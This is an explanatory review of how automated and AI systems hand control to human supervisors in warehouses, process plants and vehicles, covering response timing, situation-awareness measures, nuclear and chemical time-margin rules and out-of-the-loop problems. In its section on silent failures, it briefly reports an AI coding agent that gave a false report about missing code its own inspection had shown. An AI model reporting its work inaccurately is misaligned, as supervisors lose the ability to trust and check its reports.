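# Handing control from AI systems to human supervisors in industry and logistics: timing and situation awareness

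## What a handoff is and how the response is timed

In a handoff, an automated system passes a task, or control of a machine, to a person. Handoffs occur wherever automation does the routine work and people handle the rest, including in warehouses, process plants, ports and road freight vehicles. The supervisor is the person who oversees one or more automated systems and has to act when one of them hands over or fails. Researchers study how fast supervisors respond and how well they understand the situation when they do. Most of the measurements come from driving simulators and control rooms and few from warehouses, so a figure from one setting may not hold in another.

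An automated forklift in a cross-dock, a warehouse where incoming pallets go almost straight out again, shows the basic pattern of a handoff. The forklift drives up to a pallet, but its software cannot identify the load, so it stops with its forks lowered and sends an alert. A remote operator opens the camera view, sees torn plastic wrap hanging over the fork openings, guides the forks in manually and switches the forklift back to automatic.

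The arrangement in the torn-wrap example exists in practice. Waller (2026), in *What Autonomous Forklifts Have to Do with Surviving a Contested Battlefield*, applies a model from commercial warehouses to military supply. In this model, forklifts handle routine shuttle moves on their own, a remote operator controls them for exceptions such as an obstruction or an irregular load, and an on-site driver takes over for anything really unusual. The warehouse owner Prologis tested AI-driven forklifts with two customers in 2020, on tasks that included pallet identification. By the company's own account, the trucks did well but still needed a remote operator for situations they could not handle.

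### Four ways for work to reach a supervisor

The forklift's alert is a requested handoff, in which the machine detects that it has reached a limit and notifies someone. A planned handoff doesn't require this detection, because everyone knows when it will come. One vehicle can produce both kinds. Robotics 24/7's *Autonomous Lift Trucks* describes reach trucks, forklifts for high racking, that run automatically nearly all the time. Drivers make planned takeovers to bring the truck to a charging station or maintenance area, and unplanned ones to recover it after an exception has suspended the automation.

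*Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* (Wintersberger, Green and Riener), a classification of handoffs in automated driving, points out that the system knows about a scheduled handoff beforehand and can warn the driver in good time. If the warning comes too early, the driver may ignore it and take over when he chooses. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* (McCall, McGee and colleagues, 2019) also separates emergencies from non-emergencies. This distinction matters just as much in industry, because a freight truck that has lost the lane markings at motorway speed cannot wait for its operator as long as a stopped forklift can.

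The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has studied requested handoffs in production in a project called TRACTAT. In one of its demonstrators, a transport robot that normally drives around obstacles gets into a situation it cannot resolve. According to DFKI, the system then notifies a person and shows an overview of the robot's situation and the error. It selects the most suitable cameras near the robot, or can call a camera drone if there are none. It then offers tools that fit the problem, including remote control, and the helper may be on another continent. This amounts to a handoff briefing, the information that the machine gives the supervisor at the handoff. A demonstrator can show that these parts work together, but how quickly a distant helper understands why the robot is stuck has to be measured separately.

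TRACTAT also covers transfers from humans to autonomous systems. A worker who needs a break can pass part of the job to a robot, which may be slower but keeps production from stopping altogether. The project description, DFKI's *Transfer of Control (ToC) zwischen Autonomen Systemen und Menschen*, includes pure software agents among autonomous systems, as well as robots and cars. A follow-up project, DFKI's *Continuous Adaptive Machine-Learning of Transfer of Control Situations*, aims to have systems learn from past transfers so that some later ones become unnecessary.

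Sometimes a supervisor takes control without a request from the machine, as when a plant operator dislikes the trend on a temperature display and switches the controller to manual. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) describes a design in which the supervisor can step in at the robot's request or based on their own awareness of the situation. In a laboratory study, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had participants track targets while supervising a mobile robot with an arm that collected objects. The robot could collect an object by itself or ask for help, and the participant could rely on it or interrupt it. A model fitted to the data suggests that people interrupt more when their trust and engagement are low and the collection task is complex.

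The worst case is a silent failure, which triggers no alert. Suppose the forklift misreads a label, sets the pallet down in the wrong lane and logs the move as complete. The error surfaces when a lorry leaves without its freight. Well-documented examples from industry are hard to find, but there is one from software. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines a recorded session in which an AI agent worked on a Microsoft code library. The agent tried and failed to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a login step for installing packages was missing, although the source code it had inspected included that step. A supervisor can see the error from the failed attempt, but the false report looks like any other and can only be caught by checking it against the code.

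Interventions and silent failures are hard to measure because no signal marks their start. Wintersberger and colleagues note that most driving studies begin timing when the system issues its request. The results of these studies therefore describe requested handoffs, and a short response time in one of them is no evidence that the same person would have noticed an unannounced fault.

### Situation awareness and its measures

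Situation awareness is the standard term for how well a person understands what is going on. Most of the literature uses the three-level definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which is set out in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Level 1 is perceiving the things that matter in the surroundings, level 2 is comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and level 3 is projecting what they will do next. For the forklift operator, level 1 is seeing the loose wrap, level 2 is realising that the forks will snag it, and level 3 is expecting the top boxes to shift if the truck lifts anyway. People do not always go through the levels in order, because what they expect to happen next also directs where they look.

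Researchers still lack an agreed operational definition of situation awareness, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews that together cover at least 477 studies. Some prefer to define it as a property of the whole system of people, tools and displays instead of one person's mind. For a handoff, the individual definition seems more useful because one person has to act at that moment. But the system view is partly right, since what an operator needs to remember depends on what the screen already shows.

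The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is one of three dominant measures of situation awareness. Researchers freeze a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the displays and ask the participant about the situation, then score the answers against the facts. A study of nuclear plant operators, *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), gives examples of these questions from industry. For perception, operators wrote down the approximate range of pressures, temperatures and flows and the state of switches, valves and pumps. For comprehension, they judged the condition of equipment such as the steam generator, named the accident in progress and located the fault.

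SAGAT has the best record of the three. Moens and colleagues report that, across 152 studies, it detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted in 85.5% of cases, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. These percentages call for some caution because they treat the researchers' predictions as correct, and studies that confirm such predictions may be more likely to be published. There is also little evidence on SAGAT's reliability. It requires freezing the task, which is impossible in a working reactor or a warehouse full of moving trucks. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) notes the same problem in real-world exercises, especially those with several people at several sites. SAGAT also measures awareness only at the moment of the freeze, so a correct answer 30 seconds after an alert doesn't show whether the operator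 first understood the situation at second 10 or second 29.

With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks one question at a time while the work continues and the displays stay on, and records both the answer and how long it took. This suits live operations better, but participants may delay answering until a convenient moment, so the busiest seconds of a handoff, which matter most, can go unmeasured. Participants can also look up the answer on the display, so SPAM partly measures how fast they find information. Moens and colleagues report a sensitivity of 64% for SPAM. They also cite a comparison in which 6 of 15 SPAM studies found harm to performance or workload, while none of 11 SAGAT studies did. This is unexpected, because SPAM avoids stopping the task.

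The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) simply asks people to rate themselves afterwards. As *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lays it out, participants give ten ratings from 1 to 7, and the score is

SART = U − (D − S)

where U is understanding (three ratings: the quantity of information, its quality, and familiarity), D is the demand on attention (three ratings: instability, complexity and variability) and S is the supply of attention (four ratings: arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity). If each part is the sum of its ratings, scores run from −14 to 46. Only three of the ten ratings concern understanding at all. An operator who found the job easy and felt alert will score well even after misreading the situation completely. It is no great surprise, then, that most studies in the review by Moens and colleagues found no significant correlation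 between SART and the question-based measures. One explanation they report is that self-ratings track confidence and workload, and people also tend to rate their awareness higher when the task has gone well. SART is cheap and works anywhere. On its own it is weak evidence that a supervisor understood anything, though a high SART score next to a low SAGAT score would be a useful warning of overconfidence.

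Performance is an imperfect measure of situation awareness, though researchers may be tempted to use it as one. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* warns that the two may be different things. A meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate positive association between them, so a person can still succeed by luck with poor awareness or fail despite good awareness.

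### Stages of a response, and three clocks

A supervisor's response to a handoff has six stages. A remote forklift operator, for example, first notices the alert. He then orients himself by dropping what he was doing, finding the right truck on the screen and bringing up its cameras. He works out why the truck has stopped, decides what to do and moves the controls. Finally, the equipment responds, with some delay from the video link and only as fast as the forks can move. In a process plant this last stage can be the longest, because a vessel may keep heating for some time after the operator opens the cooling valve. In practice the stages overlap, and an operator who finds that his first explanation was wrong looks again.

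Wintersberger and colleagues treat orienting, which is easy to overlook, as a separate phase called suspension. The driver has to leave the other activity mentally and physically, and some activities block any view of the road until the driver puts them away. A warehouse supervisor halfway through recovering another truck is in much the same position.

Studies of response time often stop timing at different points but use the same name for the result, so the table below separates three measurements. The driving column follows the measurements that Wintersberger and colleagues suggest, and the forklift column gives equivalents.

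| Clock | Stops in a car when | Stops at the forklift when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | the driver turns the wheel by 2° or presses the brake by 5% | the operator accepts the alert or touches the joystick |
| Time to understanding | the driver has looked at the road and checked the mirrors | the operator can say correctly why the truck stopped and what will happen next |
| Time to stable control | steering and speed have settled | the load sits level and the truck moves as the operator intends |

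Many driving studies measure only the time until the driver is physically able to drive. Wintersberger and colleagues call this point a "sufficient" handover and reserve "full" handover for the later point at which the driver has regained complete awareness and fitness to drive. Few of the studies they discuss include the time needed for awareness to return. The later stages are hard to time, even with the measures they suggest. Mirror checks show where the driver looked, and according to Moens and colleagues, eye tracking captures only level 1 of situation awareness. The classification set no end point for stable steering and speed.

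In a hypothetical handoff, the operator accepts the alert after 5 seconds, understands the problem after 40 and has the load safely under control after 90. If a report gives only the time to accept the alert, a designer who allows 10 seconds will believe that the margin is generous. Worse, an early first action may come from someone who does not yet understand the problem. An operator who lifts the forks after 8 seconds has responded quickly but may topple the load.

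Studies often report a minimum or mean response time, which can mislead because safety depends on the slowest responses, those of supervisors who were tired, busy or new. Control also does not always pass at a single instant. A vehicle can release it gradually, or give up steering before speed, so researchers have to state when they consider the handoff complete.

### What AI agents do at work now

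An AI agent is a software system, often built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. In warehouses, the most visible automation is still the self-driving truck. ArcBest's *A smart, flexible path to warehouse automation*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes forklifts that load and unload trailers and move pallets across the building, with remote operators for moves that need precision. Deployment remains slow. Inbound Logistics (2026) reports that fitting autonomous forklifts into an existing warehouse often takes weeks or months, which the manufacturer KION hopes to shorten by scanning the building and setting up the trucks virtually. In control rooms, software helps predict equipment failures and sift large numbers of alerts, and operators still make most of the consequential decisions.

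For language-model agents, customer service offers clearer examples of handoffs than dispatch offices or control rooms do. The same mechanism would apply to a haulier whose agent answers questions about late deliveries. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examines three commercial products. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes the conversation history and relevant data to a human representative, Intercom's Fin can add a written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The paper found no evidence that any of the three establishes whether the person has understood. In the terms used above, these tools deliver a briefing but do not measure the second clock.

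Proposals for agents go further than the products. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) specifies a message that an agent sends when it declines to answer, for example because the evidence is insufficient. The message opens a case for a suitable person. The protocol also covers planned handoffs at the end of a shift, with a written record of the status, the next action and any blockers. The tasks move only after the recipient accepts them. For small ambiguities, the agent can ask a question mid-task, with a default that applies if nobody answers within a set time, so a supervisor who responds too slowly leaves the decision to the default. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that older rules for transferring control, which weigh the quality of a decision against delay and the burden of coordination, could govern when an agent acts, asks,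 seeks authorization or returns control. Such rules would have to allow for a human who may be unavailable.

### Four views of a safe handoff

People who design and study these systems disagree about what makes a handoff safe. One view is that the time between the signal and the last moment at which human action can still prevent harm must be longer than the whole response takes, including the equipment's response. Another is that the supervisor must keep doing some of the work, because people who stop following a process become slower or worse at taking it over. A third is that the supervisor needs a briefing on what has happened and what to do about it. A fourth is that the machine must be able to reach a safe state, such as stopped, isolated or holding, and wait there without causing harm.

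A design can combine all four. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly calls for situation awareness, predictability, time to intervene and a manageable load together for military agents. The right mix depends on the equipment. A forklift standing still with its forks down is already in a safe state, so its operator can start slowly and mostly needs a good camera view. An overheating reactor vessel keeps getting hotter while the operator reads the briefing, so a slow start is riskier.

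## The view that a handoff is safe when there is enough time

Engineers who design nuclear and chemical plants usually judge a handoff by comparing the time available, which ends when a person can no longer prevent harm, with the time required for the whole response. The difference between them is the margin:

margin = time available − time required

The plant may rely on the operator if the margin between the time available and the time the operator needs is large enough. Otherwise, the engineers have to change the design or automate the action. They require a margin because both times are estimates, and an operator on a bad night may be much slower than the one in the drill.

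The main appeal of this view is that it sets a test a design can fail. Anyone with a stopwatch can check whether operators can close a valve within 16 minutes, whereas it is hard to disprove a claim that they are alert and well trained.

### A tank that overflows in 20 minutes

Suppose an AI controller manages the level in a storage tank while a pump fills it. Its sensor readings start to conflict and it gives up control, but the pump keeps running. The tank will overflow in 20 minutes unless the supervisor closes the inlet valve. The alarm takes 1 minute to reach the supervisor and the valve takes 3 minutes to close, which leaves 20 − 1 − 3 = 16 minutes for the supervisor to respond.

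An analyst can subtract the valve's 3 minutes of closing time from the time available, as here, or add them to the time required, but doing both would count them twice. If the analyst leaves them out, the tank could overflow while the valve is still closing.

In the plant's drills, the median response time is 6 minutes and the 95th percentile is 13. The handoff passes on either figure, with margins of 10 and 3 minutes respectively, but the slower figure is the one to design for.

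Now suppose the supervisor is dealing with another unit and cannot turn to the alarm for 5 minutes. A 6-minute response then takes 11 minutes, which is still in time. A 13-minute response takes 18, so the valve closes 2 minutes after the tank has begun to overflow, even though the supervisor is as skilled as before. The drills did not reveal this problem because people in a drill have nothing else to do, whereas someone supervising several machines will regularly have to delay responding to some of them.

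The plant could set the alarm to sound earlier, slow the pump, fit a faster valve or put a second supervisor on the shift. It could also install a switch that closes the valve automatically at a high level. The comparison doesn't show which option is best, only that any of them has to gain at least 2 minutes, plus whatever margin the plant wants.

### Feasible and reliable actions after a fire

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked out this kind of comparison in unusual detail. Its 2007 guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852) covers what operators do by hand outside the control room after a fire to shut the reactor down and keep it stable. No AI is involved, but the situation resembles a handoff because equipment that normally works automatically or from the control room can no longer be relied on, and a person has to operate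 it by hand.

The guide originated in a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. NRC then required plants to keep such systems apart, for example with a three-hour fire barrier. A widely used barrier material later turned out not to last as long as it should, and some plants made up for missing protection by relying on manual actions by operators, without NRC's approval. NRC was willing to consider this but wanted evidence that the operators were dependable, because the walls and sprinklers they replaced are. It started to write the criteria into a rule, abandoned the attempt, and kept them as a guide for staff who review exemption requests.

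The guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if operators can complete it within the time available, and NRC counts an action that succeeds in one attempt out of three as feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions. A demonstration in which a remote helper rescues a stuck transport robot, like DFKI's, therefore shows that the handoff is feasible, but establishing that it is reliable would require many helpers to rescue many robots.

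Operators' actions can also be either preventive or reactive. Operators take a preventive action as soon as they know where the fire is, without further diagnosis. They take a reactive action after equipment has gone wrong, and must first work out what happened. Most unplanned handoffs from an AI system call for reactive actions, which is partly why these handoffs take so long. A plant can sometimes replace a reactive action with a preventive one. If the rule at the tank is to close the inlet valve whenever the controller hands over control and to investigate afterwards, operators no longer have to fit most of the diagnosis into the 16 minutes.

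NRC's time analysis has four steps:

1. The plant estimates the time available, allowing for fast and slow fires and for detectors that react late.
2. It estimates the time required and confirms the estimate with a timed demonstration. The clock covers diagnosis, finding the procedure, calling people, collecting tools, walking to the equipment, acting, and checking that the action worked.
3. It compares the two times. If the time required is shorter, the action is feasible.
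4. It allows for everything that could make a real response slower than the demonstration, and compares again. Only this step can support a claim that the action is reliable.

Most of the other criteria are conditions for the measured time to hold. Heat, smoke, radiation and poor light must not stop the operators on the way or at the equipment. The fire must not have damaged the valve they need to turn. Instruments have to show them that they need to act and then that the action worked. Radios have to work in the noise, and keys, ladders and breathing apparatus have to be in known places. The plant also needs written procedures, regular training and enough people.

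Those people must not have other duties during the fire. A member of the fire brigade cannot also turn the valve, because the same fire would require both jobs at once. The tank supervisor who was busy with another unit would fail this criterion regardless of how much time was available. This may be the hardest of NRC's criteria to meet in warehouses and control rooms where one person watches many machines.

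### Delays that a drill cannot reproduce

For the demonstration, the plant picks an established crew at random. It should not limit the choice to crews that have just had training, or lay out the tools beforehand. Even a demonstration run this way will be quicker than the response to a real event, and much of NRC's guide explains why.

Some delays come from equipment, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a radio that cuts out. Others come from the fire, which may leave water on the floor, hoses across the corridor and too many people in a small space. The operator may be on the far side of the plant when the alarm sounds, or may have to restore the equipment he is maintaining before he can leave it. In rehearsal, the crew can sometimes only pretend to turn the valve, because turning it would disturb a running reactor. People also differ in strength, memory, and how they cope with a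 breathing mask and time pressure. The NRC doesn't assume that these differences cause long delays among trained staff, but it expects the plant to check whether they do.

A plant can allow extra time for delays and other uncertainties, either by starting from a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the time required or by adding minutes for each likely delay. The NRC also wants operators to have enough time to recover from a first mistake. In a 2004 exercise, experts suggested that doubling the demonstrated time would reasonably cover the uncertainties. The NRC published this result as an illustration and said analysts need not always show that twice the demonstrated time is available.

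A weakness of the method is that the analyst controls both sides of the comparison. If the time available comes out too short, the guide allows the plant to recalculate it with less pessimistic assumptions. This is reasonable when the first calculation assumed that the fire destroys everything in the room at once, but it also gives a plant that wants to avoid building a wall an incentive to choose assumptions that yield more time. NRC also concedes that a yes-or-no analysis may not be possible when there are only tens of minutes and the action is complicated. Many handoffs in warehouses and on roads leave far less time.

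Later guidance requires stricter proof. NRC (2016) covers manual actions that a plant's safety analysis relies on, including responses to a shared failure in a digital protection system. This is about as close as nuclear regulation comes to a handoff from a failed AI controller. People who did not do the original analysis must check it, using at least two methods if the gap between the time available and the time required is limited, for example under 30 minutes. Crews then perform the action in a full simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time, with the margin added, must be shorter than the time available. A designer who cannot make the manual action succeed should consider automating it.

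NRC also expects long-term monitoring, since changes to the plant, its procedures or its training can invalidate an old result. This applies even more strongly to AI controllers, because a software update can change when the controller hands over and what state it leaves the equipment in. Drill times from before such a change no longer apply.

### Minimum times set in advance

A plant can design to fixed minimum times instead of timing its own crews. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) took this approach in its standard 58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), which was meant to help designers determine whether they could leave an action to an operator or needed an automatic system or a redesign. The 1994 edition set separate minimum intervals for diagnosis and for the operator's action, with further intervals for work outside the control room.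 Designers had to allow at least these times before they could rely on an operator to act.

The intervals were deliberately generous. According to the 1994 edition, quoted in NRC's 2007 guide, operators should in practice be able to respond correctly in less time. ANS therefore warned against using the intervals to set actual operator times in procedures or training.

The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), has a different emphasis. It covers criteria and methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time requirements of "time-limited manual actions". A fixed minimum is harder to manipulate than a plant's own estimate and can apply before there is a crew to time. But it is the same whether an alarm is clear or confusing, and nobody has decades of operating experience from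 which to set one for AI supervision.

### Process safety time in chemical plants

In the chemical industry, the time available is closely related to process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, give two versions of it that are easy to confuse. The definition in the international standard IEC 61511 starts the clock when something fails. Their own formula starts it when the alarm sounds:

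process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

One of their cases is a gas compressor that normally discharges at 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by a steady 4°C a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have (120 − 80) ÷ 4 = 10 minutes after the alarm. Counted from the failure, at 62°C, the time would be 14.5 minutes, but the alarm would not sound until 4.5 minutes had passed. For the tank, the times are 19 minutes from the alarm and 20 minutes from the failure.

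Real temperatures and pressures do not rise steadily, so Akintoye and Harrow checked their estimates with a simulation of part of a para-xylene plant. They simulated three faults: an overheating compressor discharge, rising pressure in a distillation column and falling liquid level at the bottom of the column. In all three, the process safety time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA 191, an industry guide, recommended as the minimum for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They concluded that an alarm would not be effective as a separate layer of protection in these cases. The alarm could still be useful, but the plant could not count it in the safety calculation.

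Other practitioners accept much shorter times. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017), William Bridges, who runs a process safety consultancy, sets a maximum allowable response time, within which the operator must diagnose the problem, make the change and get out of harm's way. He usually wants this to be no more than half of the process safety time. It should also be longer than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and longer than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. In return he expects a great deal of preparation, including a troubleshooting guide for each alarm, ideally one click away on the operator's screen. Operators may also need to practise each response once a year. One reason he gives for keeping a human in the role is that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting down the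 process unnecessarily.

These rules give different verdicts on the tank:

| Test | What the tank would need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | A response within 16 minutes | Passes at the median (6) and the 95th percentile (13) |
| Double the drill time | 12 minutes at the median, or 26 at the 95th percentile, within 16 | Passes at the median, fails at the 95th percentile |
| Half of the process safety time | A response within 9.5 minutes | Passes at the median, fails at the 95th percentile |
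| A minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for the operator | At least 20 minutes from alarm to overflow | Fails, with 19 |

Whether there is "enough time" depends heavily on the choice of margin, which rests on judgement about how wrong the estimates could be. The stricter rules look right in this example, because 5 minutes of ordinary distraction used up the 3 minutes that the plain comparison left.

### How much credit an operator's response earns

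Even with plenty of time, operators sometimes do the wrong thing or nothing. Safety engineers therefore estimate the chance of failure. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), they usually assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. HSE thinks a failure rate of one in a hundred, but no lower, may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular review of all three.

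The number matters because plants claim risk reduction from alarms. If a protective measure fails one time in ten, it cuts the frequency of the accident by a factor of 10. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* divides alarms that protect against major accidents and need a human response into two classes. The lower class covers claimed risk reductions of up to a factor of 10. Above that, the alarm and the operator's response count as part of a safety instrumented system, the separate protective equipment that brings a process to a safe state. Relevant good practice then comes from the stricter standard for such systems.

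A typical operator, who fails one time in 10, therefore reduces the risk by a factor of exactly 10, the boundary value, if the equipment never fails. Suppose the sensor and alarm together fail one time in 20, independently of the operator. The whole chain then works with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and fails with a probability of 0.145, so it reduces the risk by a factor of about 7. A plant that claims a factor of more than 10 is claiming that its operator is better than usual and its equipment is very good.

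HSE cites industry guidance that a safety-related alarm should stay on view while it is active, and that the plant should state and verify its claims about the operator's workload and performance. Under the same guidance, the operator should have a clear written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". A rule to close the inlet valve whenever the alarm sounds would meet this requirement. A supervisor who takes over from an AI agent halfway through a complicated job seldom has such a simple response, because what to do depends on what the agent has already done.

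The one-in-ten figure is a convention, not a measurement of people who supervise AI systems. It applies to each alarm, so the risk also depends on how often handoffs occur. If the tank's controller handed over control five times a year and the supervisor failed one time in ten, the plant could expect an overflow about every two years unless something else prevented it. Halving the number of handoffs would reduce overflows as much as halving the supervisor's failure rate.

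The alarm also has to be independent of whatever failed, because extra response time doesn't help an operator who never receives the alarm. Bridges does not allow a plant to count the control system and an alarm displayed on it as two separate layers of protection, or to rely on an operator to correct an accident sequence that the operator's own error began. If the tank's AI controller sends its own alarm, a crash could stop both the controller and the alarm. Akintoye and Harrow recall the Buncefield oil depot, where a level sensor failed and the high-level alarm never reached the operator. A separate safety switch then failed to cut off the flow, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

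### The warning in an automated car

Road vehicles have far less time for a handoff. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a lane on motorway-type roads. It requires the car to request a takeover early enough for a safe transition to manual driving, but sets no single warning time for all situations. If the driver fails to respond, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop, but generally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

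The car therefore normally has to wait at least 10 seconds for the driver. This minimum does not show that a driver can understand the traffic in that time, which is a question for the takeover experiments. The regulation relies less than the nuclear rules on a time margin and more on what the vehicle does if the driver never responds. A haulier that copied only the 10-second figure would leave out the part that protects an unresponsive driver.

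### Whether a clock can measure understanding

Critics of this view object that response time measures how fast people act, not whether they have understood the situation. A forklift operator could respond within 8 seconds but lift a load without realising that it is snagged. In its 2016 guidance, NRC recognises that a crew may fail at a task because it misunderstands the state of the plant, and that a high workload can leave too little time to keep that understanding up to date.

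Defenders can reply that a proper time analysis already includes diagnosis. The NRC defines diagnosis time as the time operators need to evaluate the data, determine that they have to act and decide to do so. In its fire demonstrations, operators have to work out from simulated instrument readings that the action is needed, and timing continues until they have checked the result. Akintoye and Harrow divide the response into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. On this account, a tank supervisor who closes the wrong valve after 2 minutes has not yet responded and is still using up his 16 minutes.

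The reply deals with the misuse of response times, such as a report that stops timing when the operator accepts the alarm, but it works less well for failures that nobody foresaw. A drill measures how long people take to diagnose a fault that its designers thought of, usually one with a procedure. If an AI controller fails in a way that matches no procedure, the plant has no good estimate of the diagnosis time for the comparison.

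Extra time also does little to help a supervisor who has reached the wrong conclusion and sees no reason to doubt it. NRC's 2007 guide describes how one faulty pressure signal can corrupt a second reading that the system calculates from it, so that both look normal. Something similar could happen at the tank if the level sensor stuck at 60% and every display relied on it. The supervisor might check the screen, decide within a minute that the alarm was false and return to other work. He would probably do the same with 60 minutes instead of 16, unless he had a second sensor or someone to send to the tank.

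## The view that the supervisor must be kept at work

The tank supervisor has 16 minutes to respond, which is plenty for someone who has been controlling the level all morning. A supervisor who spent the morning on other units while the AI controller ran the tank must first find out which pump is running and how fast the level is rising, and may then handle the valve badly. Researchers call a person who has lost touch with a process in this way "out of the loop". People who hold this view doubt that a longer warning can make up for that, so they would give the supervisor some of the work even where the machine could do it alone.

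### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for this view in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly with process plants in mind. She observed that designers who think the operator unreliable still leave him the tasks they could not automate. These usually include taking over when the automation fails, but by then the automation has removed the easy work that kept him in practice.

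Bainbridge's first concern was that operators would lose their skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting quickly and smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. The skill fades without use, especially the feel for how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again. If he takes over and the temperature starts to swing, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has overcorrected. He also needs more skill than normal, since people usually take over because something is wrong. Bainbridge feared too that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

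Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but someone then has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

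Her third point concerns knowledge of what the process is doing now. An operator in control remembers few raw readings but does remember what he has concluded from them, such as where the pressure is heading and what he will have to do about it in ten minutes. This picture takes time to build, and anyone who has to act sooner has very little information to go on.

Bainbridge remarks that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they are due to take over, to get a feel for the process. This is weak evidence of how long a supervisor needs after a handoff, because she cites no measurements and is describing people preparing to run a plant by hand, probably on an ordinary day and with a colleague still at the controls. A single tank should also take less time to understand than a whole plant. Still, a supervisor who needed even a quarter of an hour would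 have only one of his 16 minutes left to act.

### How people fall out of the loop

At least five mechanisms can put a supervisor out of the loop, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar problem is a lapse of vigilance, in which the supervisor's attention drifts from what he is supposed to be watching. The research review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) links these lapses to mind wandering, or thinking about matters unrelated to the task. In one simulator experiment it describes, pilots' minds wandered more under higher automation when they did not have to interact with the system, although they could have used the time to plan the flight. The review also cites an analysis of aviation incident reports, in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation involved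 a probable lapse of vigilance. Because that figure covers only those incidents, it does not show how often supervisors lapse.

Even a supervisor who is wide awake can come to rely on a machine that rarely fails. He has learned that checking it is usually a waste of time, so he attends to something else. In another experiment that Gouraud and colleagues describe, people without pilot training detected more than 70% of engine problems in a flight simulator when they monitored the engines by hand. When automation took over the monitoring and they had two other tasks, they detected far fewer of its failures. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. This suggests that the other tasks drew their attention away, and a warehouse supervisor with several trucks always has other work.

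A third mechanism is passive processing. A person who has to choose the next action must work out what state the process is in, whereas someone watching a computer choose can skip that step. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, therefore count people who merely accept or reject a computer's actions as out of the loop, along with monitors and supervisors. By this classification, an employee who approves each action of an AI agent is out of the loop, even though some companies use such approvals to keep a "human in the loop".

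Even an attentive supervisor may get poor feedback from the equipment. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot failed, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A display can also make two very different commands look alike. SA Technologies lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case, in which the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the selection button showed the unit but the display did not.

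Loss of skill develops more slowly than the other mechanisms and can remain after they have all been addressed. A supervisor may understand exactly what is wrong with the tank and still overcorrect. Practice on a simulator can restore his skill, but he won't learn from it how the tank has behaved over the past few hours.

### Experiments in which the automation fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored expertise, and then let the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people kept while using the automation was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive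 processing.

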